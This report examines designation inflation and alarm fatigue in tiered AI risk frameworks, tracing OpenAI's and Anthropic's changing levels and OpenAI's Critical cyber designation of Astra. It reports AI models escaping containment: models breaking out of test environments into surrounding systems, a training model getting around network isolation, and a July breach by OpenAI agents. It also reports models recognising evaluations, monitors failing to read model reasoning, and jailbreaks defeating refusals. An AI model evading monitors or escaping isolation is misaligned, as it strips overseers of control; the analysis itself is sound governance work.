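# Designation inflation and alarm fatigue in tiered AI risk classification

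## What a risk tier is for, and how a label stops being informative

Tiered risk classification sorts AI models into ordered bands according to the harm their abilities could make possible, with stricter protections for the higher bands. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such scheme in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. California requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to defining tiers.

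By 2026 many of the leading models sit in the upper risk tiers. A tier that holds nearly every leading model no longer helps people tell those models apart, and people who see the same warning on release after release may stop acting on it. It is hard to tell whether either has happened, partly because several different processes can increase the number of models with an elevated label.

### Models, tests and tiers

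A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such models can currently do, though definitions differ on how near. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It compares this with the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed line for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, and lets the boundary move with the technology.

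All of these definitions are relative, because they place the frontier wherever the best models are. Most of the danger thresholds that developers set are absolute, or at least start out that way. If models keep improving, every frontier model will eventually be above any fixed threshold, even if nobody makes a mistake.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Some evaluations are sets of questions with a score. Others are uplift studies, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes as measuring how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities. Developers usually combine several kinds. METR reports that Anthropic ran trials of how far Claude 3.7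 Sonnet helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

A tier is one band in an ordered classification, and a threshold is the stated condition a model must meet to enter it. Microsoft's framework, which METR excerpts, sets four tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the low level, a model either does not answer questions about such attacks or gives only information that is already public. At medium, it gives some help to a person with doctoral training who wants to develop a known threat. At high, it gives meaningful help to that expert with a novel threat, or to someone with an ordinary science degree with a known one. At critical, it gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and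 deliver a known one. The levels rise with both the danger of the weapon and the inexperience of the person who could make it. Because no level is defined by a test score, someone at the company has to judge whether a model's scores amount to "meaningful" help.

A designation is that judgement made formally, a decision that a model is in a given tier or that the developer will treat it as if it were. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, was the first the company had designated Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its two current levels. OpenAI had earlier assessed only that Astra might reach that level, but after more evidence and further evaluations it concluded that the model did.

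Ruling a model in means showing that it is above a threshold, and ruling it out means showing that it is below. There is a wide zone between the two in which the developer can show neither. A model that fails an easy biology quiz probably cannot guide a novice through a laboratory, but one that passes may or may not be able to, since answering questions about a procedure is different from getting a beginner through it. A developer makes a precautionary designation when it designates a model in this zone because it cannot rule the tier out. The practice is common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

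### Trigger and signal

Safeguards are the security, access and misuse protections that a designation requires. They include measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), limits on who may use the model, and filters that refuse or flag dangerous requests. The main purpose of a designation is to trigger these protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this arrangement as "if-then": if a model crosses the threshold, the developer must do certain things before deploying it or training it further. The forum argues that this helps companies avoid both paying for protections too early and rushing to add them too late.

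A designation is also a signal to people outside the company. The forum writes that crossing a capability threshold "signals entry into a new phase of heightened risk". A regulator may then want to look more closely at the model, a hospital to patch its systems sooner, and a journalist to report the news.

A risk tier used as a trigger has to apply to the right models and lead to a definite action, while one used as a signal has to distinguish a model from others and keep the same meaning long enough for outsiders to learn it. Companies often write their policies with the trigger in mind, and the signal is a by-product. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's policy under which the company keeps a list of capabilities that may need stronger protection, but leaves both the exact threshold and the required safeguards to a later version.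 This is a sensible working rule for staff, but an outsider who learns that a model has reached a capability on the list can predict very little from it.

The same label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft's "high" describes what a model can do. Meta also uses "moderate", "high" and "critical", but according to the Frontier Model Forum it assigns them by the model's potential to enable a catastrophe given how Meta plans to release it, whether closed, limited or open to download. A model could therefore be high on one scale and moderate on the other even if both companies agreed on the facts.

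### Hits, misses and false alarms

A designation is a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions in engineering and psychology, there are four possible outcomes. A warning is a hit if the danger is real and a false alarm if it is not. Giving no warning is a miss if the danger is real and a correct rejection if it is not.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, set out the theory with a forecaster who must decide whether to warn of a tornado. Storms that will produce a tornado tend to show stronger evidence than storms that will not, but the two groups overlap, so some tornadoes come from storms with weak evidence and some storms with strong evidence produce none. The forecaster picks a level of evidence and warns above it. Because of the overlap, every level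 produces errors. Raising it cuts false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

There are therefore two separate ways to change how a warning system behaves. A better test separates the two groups further, so both kinds of error can decrease at once. Brooks and Correia measure this separation as the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, called d′ (d-prime). Moving the threshold leaves the groups' overlap unchanged, so reducing one kind of error increases the other.

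Tornado warnings have changed in both ways. In the early 1990s d′ grew, most likely because of a new radar network. In 2012 d′ stayed about the same, but detection dropped sharply. Forecasters had warned in advance of about 70% of tornadoes in 2011, but only about half from 2013 to 2016. The false alarm ratio fell as well. Brooks and Correia interpret this as a higher warning threshold, adopted after the deadly spring of 2011 brought calls for fewer false alarms. They estimate that, near the conditions of the time, a cut in the false alarm ratio would bring a fall in detection about twice as large.

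Changes in warning results don't prove that forecasters changed their threshold. Glahn (2005), replying to an earlier paper by Brooks, pointed out that nobody counts the storms for which forecasters correctly issued no warning, so the analysis has to assume how many of the difficult cases really contain a tornado. If that proportion changes over the years, forecasters can appear to have changed their threshold even if they haven't. Brooks and Correia have a partial answer for 2012, since the strength and duration of tornadoes were distributed much the same before and after, and warnings for severe thunderstorms, which were not under the same pressure, hardly changed. The objection is stronger for AI, because the mix of models under test changes with every release.

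In these terms, a precautionary designation sets a low threshold. A developer who designates every model that it cannot rule out accepts more false alarms in order to avoid misses, while one who designates only models that it has ruled in will have few false alarms and, very possibly, some dangerous misses. Bengio and colleagues describe the same choice for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

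### Twenty models

How informative a label is depends on the models being tested. Suppose 2 of 20 frontier models have a dangerous capability, and a test catches both but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. On average it flags 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.6 models, and about 36% of those have the capability.

The share of flags that are correct is known as the positive predictive value. It depends on the test and also on how common the capability is, a dependence that *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical study of flagging suspects in large populations, calls the base-rate trap. If b is the share of models with the capability, s the share of those that the test catches, and q the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, then

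share of flags that are correct = s·b / (s·b + q·(1 − b)).

Here b is 0.1, s is 1 and q is 0.2. The false alarm ratio, the share of issued warnings not followed by the event, is one minus this value, or 64%. It is easily confused with q, the share of harmless models that receive a warning, which is only 20%.

If the capability spreads until 18 of the 20 models have it, the same test flags 18 + 0.2 × 2 = 18.4 models on average, and 98% of the flags are correct. The false alarm ratio has dropped to 2%, although the test and its threshold have not changed.

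| | 2 of 20 have the capability | 18 of 20 have the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 5.6 | 18.4 |
| Flags that are correct | 36% | 98% |
| Entropy of the label | 0.86 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Information the label gives about the capability | 0.21 bits | 0.33 bits |

Entropy, in the third row, measures how uncertain a person is about a model's label before looking. If p is the share of models with the flag, entropy equals −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that every model carries has an entropy of zero because people already know what it will be. As the share of flagged models rises from 28% to 92%, entropy falls from 0.86 bits to 0.40, so the label becomes less informative even though it becomes more accurate.

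The label is less informative only in the sense that it no longer separates models from each other as well. The last row gives the mutual information between label and capability, which is the amount by which seeing the label reduces uncertainty about whether the model has the capability. It goes up, because 0.65 of the original 0.86 bits were noise from false alarms that fell at random on harmless models. The label is therefore better evidence than before about whether a model has the capability.

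Once capability is common, a missing flag is also more informative than a flag. When capability was rare, a flag raised the probability that a model was dangerous from 10% to 36%. Now a flag raises it only from 90% to 98%, while a missing flag lowers it from 90% to zero.

Of the 18 capable models, one may just clear the threshold and another may be far past it, but both get the same label. This loss of distinctions among models in the top band of a scale is called a ceiling effect, and it can occur even when every label is applied correctly.

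### Four things that look alike

When an outsider hears that most frontier models are now in an elevated tier, the reason could be real capability growth. In the case of the 18 capable models, the labels changed only because the models did. There is also evidence of growth outside the companies' tiers. The Singapore Consensus reports that models have overtaken doctoral-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that new cyber capabilities raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The vulnerability count is the stronger evidence because it concerns flaws in working software, whereas beating experts on a benchmark doesn't show how much a model would help a beginner.

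The outsider could instead be seeing designation inflation, which is growth in the share of models in elevated tiers that exceeds the growth in the capability the tier is supposed to mark. If the rate of wrong flags rises from 20% to 80% in the population where only 2 models have the capability, the test flags 16.4 models. That is close to the 18.4 flagged in the population with real growth, but only 12% of the flags are correct, compared with 98% under real growth. Someone who can only count labels can't tell which case it is.

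Saturated evaluations can cause designation inflation. An evaluation is saturated when models score so high on it that it can no longer rule out the capability it tests for or separate strong models. If a biology quiz is too easy, models that could not help anyone in a laboratory also pass it, and a cautious developer designates them all. Capabilities may still be growing, since models saturate tests by getting better at something. Saturation is therefore a reason to build a harder test, but it doesn't show what that test would find. Tests can also underestimate models. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected, and a designation based on such a test may come too late or not at all.

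Alarm fatigue is a person's slower or weaker response to warnings after receiving many that needed no action. A high false alarm ratio is the obvious cause, and Brooks and Correia list loss of trust in the warning system as a possible consequence of false alarms. A label with a false alarm ratio of 2%, however, might still cause fatigue. Each of the 18 correct designations requires the developer to do something, but a hospital's security officer may have nothing to do after the eighteenth announcement that the first did not already prompt, and so may stop reading them.

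Fatigue is also harder to measure here than with tornadoes, because a forecast doesn't affect whether a tornado touches down. If a developer designates a model, adds safeguards and no attack follows, the designation may have been a false alarm, or the safeguards may have worked.

### When the line itself moves

All of this assumes that the tier keeps its meaning. Threshold drift is a change, in either direction, in what a tier requires while its name stays the same. Companies revise their frameworks often. OpenAI has cut its four risk levels to two, and Anthropic has redefined its AI Safety Levels. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again.

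The choice of baseline can also build drift into the rules. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a static baseline, which compares a model with the world at a fixed date, from a marginal one, which compares it with whatever is already available. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model made possible something "net new" compared with what was already available, including other companies' frontier models. Under a static baseline the tier keeps the same meaning every year, but it fills up as models improve and no longer helps distinguish between them. Under a marginal baseline the tier need not fill, because each release raises the standard that the next must exceed, but its meaning shifts over time. The forum calls the danger here "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and none crosses the line alone, but the total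 grows.

Safeguards can weaken too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes provisions that let a company reduce its protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The rationale is that the extra risk would then be small. GovAI argues that the practice could still increase total risk. A model under such a provision might keep its designation while its protections are reduced, and an outsider who knows only the designation would not notice.

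### A label that every model carries

A label that applies to every model can still be useful. Whether a model needs protection against theft and misuse depends on what it can do, not on how many others can do the same. If 18 of 20 models can help a novice make a weapon, all 18 need safeguards, and it would be a mistake to exempt some of them to keep the label scarce.

A trigger should be judged by whether its protections are worth their cost. Suppose safeguards cost c for each model and prevent an expected loss of h for each model that has the capability. In the population with 2 capable models and 5.6 flags, protecting every flagged model costs 5.6c and prevents 2h, so it is worthwhile when h is more than 2.8 times c. With inflation to 16.4 flags, h must be more than 8.2 times c. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, h may easily exceed even that threshold, so a label that is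 wrong most of the time can still be a reasonable trigger. The cost includes engineering and also the mistaken refusals that users with legitimate work in biology or security receive. Brooks and Correia know of no estimate of the costs of the two kinds of error even for tornado warnings, which have decades of records.

A label applied to every case fails when the response depends on picking out a few cases for scarce attention. For example, in *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for using language models to find employees who threaten their own company's security, two models had the same overall accuracy score of 0.80, but one escalated 3 people for investigation and the other escalated 41. *OrgForge-IT* describes a model that reaches its accuracy by flagging everyone as a review system, not a detection system. That rules it out for investigators with limited hours, but covering every case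 may be the purpose of a safeguard that a company can apply to every model it sells.

If every model is already in the top tier, no further condition exists to trigger stronger protections as the models improve. The European code of practice, in the passage that METR quotes, addresses this by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

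## OpenAI's move from four risk levels to High and Critical

OpenAI started with four risk levels and later removed the two that all its released models had occupied, leaving High and Critical. None of its models reached Critical until Astra did on 1 September 2026, so until then OpenAI had an unreached tier, as the European code asks.

### Four levels and two scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, released in December 2023, set four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) in four domains. The domains were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and do AI research without people. The framework defined each level separately for each domain. In persuasion, a Low model's writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a Medium model's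 was about as persuasive as an ordinary op-ed. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI planned to give each model two scores in each domain. The pre-mitigation score described the model at its most dangerous, without protections and with extra training aimed at the misuse in question. OpenAI would get the post-mitigation score by running the same tests with the protections in place. It could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was High or lower. If a model scored High before mitigation, OpenAI also had to strengthen its security against theft.

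OpenAI published the scores in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In August 2024, GPT-4o was rated Medium in persuasion and Low in the other three domains. That December, the reasoning model o1 was rated Medium in persuasion and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In February 2025, the web-research agent Deep research was rated Medium in all four domains. OpenAI could release all three, so the differences did not affect its decisions, but anyone comparing the cards could see capability rising domain by domain.

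### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels. High is for "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical is for capabilities that pose a real danger of creating "a qualitatively new threat vector" for such harm, one without precedent. Severe harm means death or serious injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

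OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and suitable security controls while it develops one. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, so its rule for Critical was to halt further development until it had.

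The duties at High vary by domain. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and, before any external release, against misuse. In cybersecurity, it must also protect against the model acting harmfully if it uses the model internally at large scale. In AI self-improvement, only the security controls against theft apply.

OpenAI said in its change log that it dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day, described the remaining thresholds as mapping to specific commitments. Medium had been the highest score a deployed model could have, so the explanation is a little odd on its own. It makes more sense given that OpenAI also stopped re-running its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed, and began to assess each safeguard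 directly. Without a post-mitigation score, no rule depended on Medium any longer.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, agreed that the old approach was wrong. Protections usually work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly, but a user can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat a model's refusals. A protected model could therefore score Medium and still be dangerous.

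### What the critics said was lost

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted most of OpenAI's case about the lower levels. Thezvi wrote that every model OpenAI would build was at least Low, any decent one was by then at least Medium, and everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released. But thezvi thought people had lost a scale for comparing models and arguing about them. For example, thezvi rated GPT-4-Turbo, from November 2023, at 2.1 in cybersecurity and 1.5 in persuasion, where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical.

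Those decimals were thezvi's own estimates, since OpenAI published only whole levels. On the old scale, Deep research already had a Medium in every domain, so a stronger model would have received the same ratings unless it reached High somewhere. Keeping Low and Medium would probably have preserved useful comparisons only for months. Since the change, though, outsiders have had no official way to tell a model far below High from one that nearly reached it.

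OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion caused a sharper disagreement. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

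According to thezvi, a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to stop it, which could make the harm impossible to remedy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the decision to stop rating persuasion, and treats manipulation and deception as more worrying than models changing people's opinions. Thezvi's argument applies mainly to the old High and Critical levels, which no model had reached. But a company that stops rating persuasion loses its usual means of noticing when a model reaches those levels.

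High and Critical also changed meaning. In 2023 a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version replaced that phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is an easier condition to meet. Both versions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

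OpenAI raised the threshold for High in biology. In 2023, a model that let an expert develop a novel threat was rated High. Under the new rules, High covers help to novices with known threats, and Critical covers help to experts with highly dangerous new ones. A model that helped experts make a new but less dangerous agent, and gave novices no useful help, would have been High before and would now have no level. In thezvi's opinion, the biology definitions had improved and the cybersecurity ones were essentially unchanged.

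The High threshold in cybersecurity has since become looser in another way. The framework requires a model to automate attacks, or to automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that models might greatly help human attackers long before they automated anything. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, written as the company prepared for its first High models in this domain, High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. This partly meets the objection, but OpenAI has now described the same level in two ways, one easier to reach than the other.

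### The designation record

The table lists the main designations since April 2025. The 2025 and February 2026 designations come from OpenAI's system cards, except that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is inferred from OpenAI's statement that it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the November designations from OpenAI.

| Date | Model | Domain | Level | Basis |
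|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity | Below High | Ruled out, including after hostile fine-tuning |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking model) | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cybersecurity | Below High | Judged below |
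| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High | Precautionary |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | High | Unclear: OpenAI "assessed" it at High |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical not ruled out | Precautionary |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Shown |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Shown, by OpenAI's account |
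| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology and chemistry | High | Shown, by OpenAI's account |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Shown, by OpenAI's account |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Cybersecurity | Critical | Shown, by OpenAI's account |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Biology and chemistry | High | Shown, by OpenAI's account |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | AI self-improvement | Below High | Judged below |

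ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI said it would treat the model as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used nearly the same reasoning for GPT-5 three weeks later.

OpenAI has used the High label when it could not rule a capability out and, later, when it stated that a model had the capability. Someone who reads only that a model is "High in biology" can't tell which of these applies. OpenAI could not rule the capability out for GPT-5, but it says that GPT-6.2 Astra has it.

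OpenAI did not designate every model High. In August 2025, in the same week as GPT-5, it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Under the framework, testers take the planned level of access into account, and someone who has the weights can retrain a model to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. The system card reports that this version still did not reach High, and the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such decisions, agreed.

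The label did distinguish gpt-oss from GPT-5. A High designation would have made releasing gpt-oss very hard to justify, because most High safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring users and banning accounts, don't work once people run a model on their own computers. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to find the model below the threshold. The hostile training is decent evidence that this didn't sway the result, since it was a harder test than evaluating the unmodified model, although OpenAI ran the test itself.

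OpenAI has since brought back something like the old lower levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California law and the European code. The framework has three tiers each for cyber, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. In cyber and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical, and Tier 1 covers weaker models. The framework also has a category for harmful manipulation, close to the persuasion domain that OpenAI dropped, but without worked-out tiers.

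The tiers do not bring back the distinctions that thezvi missed. Tier 1 in cyber ranges from help no better than public information to material assistance with known attack methods, two kinds of help that the 2023 framework had put at different levels. OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks.

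### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence was preliminary and came from a few days of internal tests and expert assessment. The company put Astra under stricter security, with isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet those requirements. It also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, and said it would invite government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

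Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads. OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as great and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

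Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Ignoring an alert is therefore supposed to stop the work, though staff with alarm fatigue may still dismiss alerts too quickly.

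On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run, and on 1 September it designated Astra Critical. This time it claimed to have shown the capability. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. This evidence fits the 2025 wording much better than the 2023 wording, which required success across all software. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many systems count as "many".

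The designation came with limits on release. OpenAI first gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said it would apply stricter refusals to accounts it judged higher risk. The public product also includes monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these may interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

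OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Part of its case was a test, prompted by the Hugging Face incident in July, in which models could try to break into surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, thezvi describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, even when it doesn't say so, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) also reported that Astra's system card recorded a substantial decline in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning to detect problems. OpenAI's extra monitoring relies partly on that reasoning.

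### Whether the designation changed what OpenAI did

OpenAI behaved differently in August 2026, when it paused parts of its AI development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had done so over safety concerns. But the Hugging Face breach, by OpenAI agents other than Astra, had happened a few weeks earlier and gave the company a separate, strong reason to slow down.

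OpenAI's statements don't make clear whether the breach or the possibility of a Critical rating caused the training pause. On 18 August it cited both, and told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach specifically. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused the training after the breach to harden its systems. Some measures, such as no longer running models in research clusters where they could execute code, began immediately after the breach, before anyone had suggested a Critical rating.

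Other measures depended on the tier. OpenAI monitored training and evaluation that used tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, but after 7 August it extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The strictest security rules applied to Astra and other cyber-related work, and OpenAI paused the parts of that work that could not yet meet them. The designation also brought limits on Astra's cyber functions, though OpenAI has had some cyber safeguards in place since its first High model in February. On this evidence, a new top designation still changed OpenAI's conduct, but less than the headlines about pauses suggest.

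Most of the effect on development came from the precautionary step. By the time OpenAI made the formal designation, it had restarted its largest run. A precautionary designation should work this way, because protections are most useful before the company is sure. But outsiders who waited for the word "Critical" heard it when the strictest restrictions on training were ending. They also had trouble following the difference between "cannot rule out" and "is", since Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk.

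OpenAI also responded less strictly than a literal reading of its rules suggests. The 2025 framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards for Critical, but OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements. This is defensible if those requirements count as the missing standard for Critical safeguards, which OpenAI was still writing.

The 2023 framework included an example of nearly the same situation, a forecast of Critical capability in cybersecurity. In the example, the company stopped training the model until protections were ready, and continued development only after an outside audit confirmed that they were sufficient. In its three posts up to 1 September, OpenAI reported outside testing and red-teaming (simulated attacks to defeat the protections) but no such audit.

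The effect may also be hard to repeat. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI has no higher level. The two models still differ in self-improvement, where Astra is High and Sol is not. thezvi doubted that they were Critical in biology but was not sure, and would have worried more if they had not already been Critical in cybersecurity. That is reasonable if the same safeguards cover both domains, but it also shows how a top label in one domain can make a reader pay less attention to another.

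### A revision still to come

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It did not publish an update before Astra reached that level. On 18 August it announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and brings together its safeguards across training and deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the existing document dated from 2023.

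OpenAI then issued guidance on particular stages. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning that treat safety cases as a long-term goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method is common in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quoted the company as saying it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

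OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next. In research, where OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now believes that models should be trained without live internet access. Once staff or the public use the model, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

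Under this approach, a model's tier decides less. OpenAI wrote that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and did not present this as the result of a new designation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post, describes an 11-day halt to training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, which OpenAI ordered after a model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September. A scheme based only on capability levels would not have required this halt.

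OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. It designated the GPT-6.2 models under the same two levels and three domains as before. The 2025 version still requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified the safeguards, although it has now released three models at that level.

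## How Anthropic's AI Safety Levels were redefined and partly replaced

Like OpenAI, Anthropic began with the idea that a model with a specified dangerous ability needs stricter protections, but it has changed its labels more often. It issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog in the ninth, version 3.4 (2026), records changes to both the thresholds and the definition of a level.

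### From levels of models to sets of safeguards

The first policy set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each level. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

Until October 2024, "ASL" referred to both models and safeguards. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then limited the term to groups of safeguards and moved the descriptions of dangerous abilities into separate Capability Thresholds, each with its own Required Safeguards. Read strictly, "this model is at ASL-3" now describes how Anthropic protects the model, not what the model can do.

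The first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because Anthropic had come to believe that the level of ability in the original threshold did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that each model is far enough below the thresholds. A model therefore gets the stricter safeguards if Anthropic can't make that case, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

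In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reasoning is sound, since a model may be advanced in biology and mediocre at AI research. But the change meant outsiders no longer had advance notice of what the next level would be.

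### ASL-3 without a verdict

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company was uncertain whether the model had met the threshold that called for them. Two months later, OpenAI made the same kind of precautionary designation for ChatGPT agent.

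ASL-3 was mainly a defence against people with modest resources and expertise who wanted chemical or biological weapons. It included classifiers (separate models that screen users' requests and the answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, kept the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But in the same month that Anthropic put the ASL-3 security standard into effect, this version made it slightly easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

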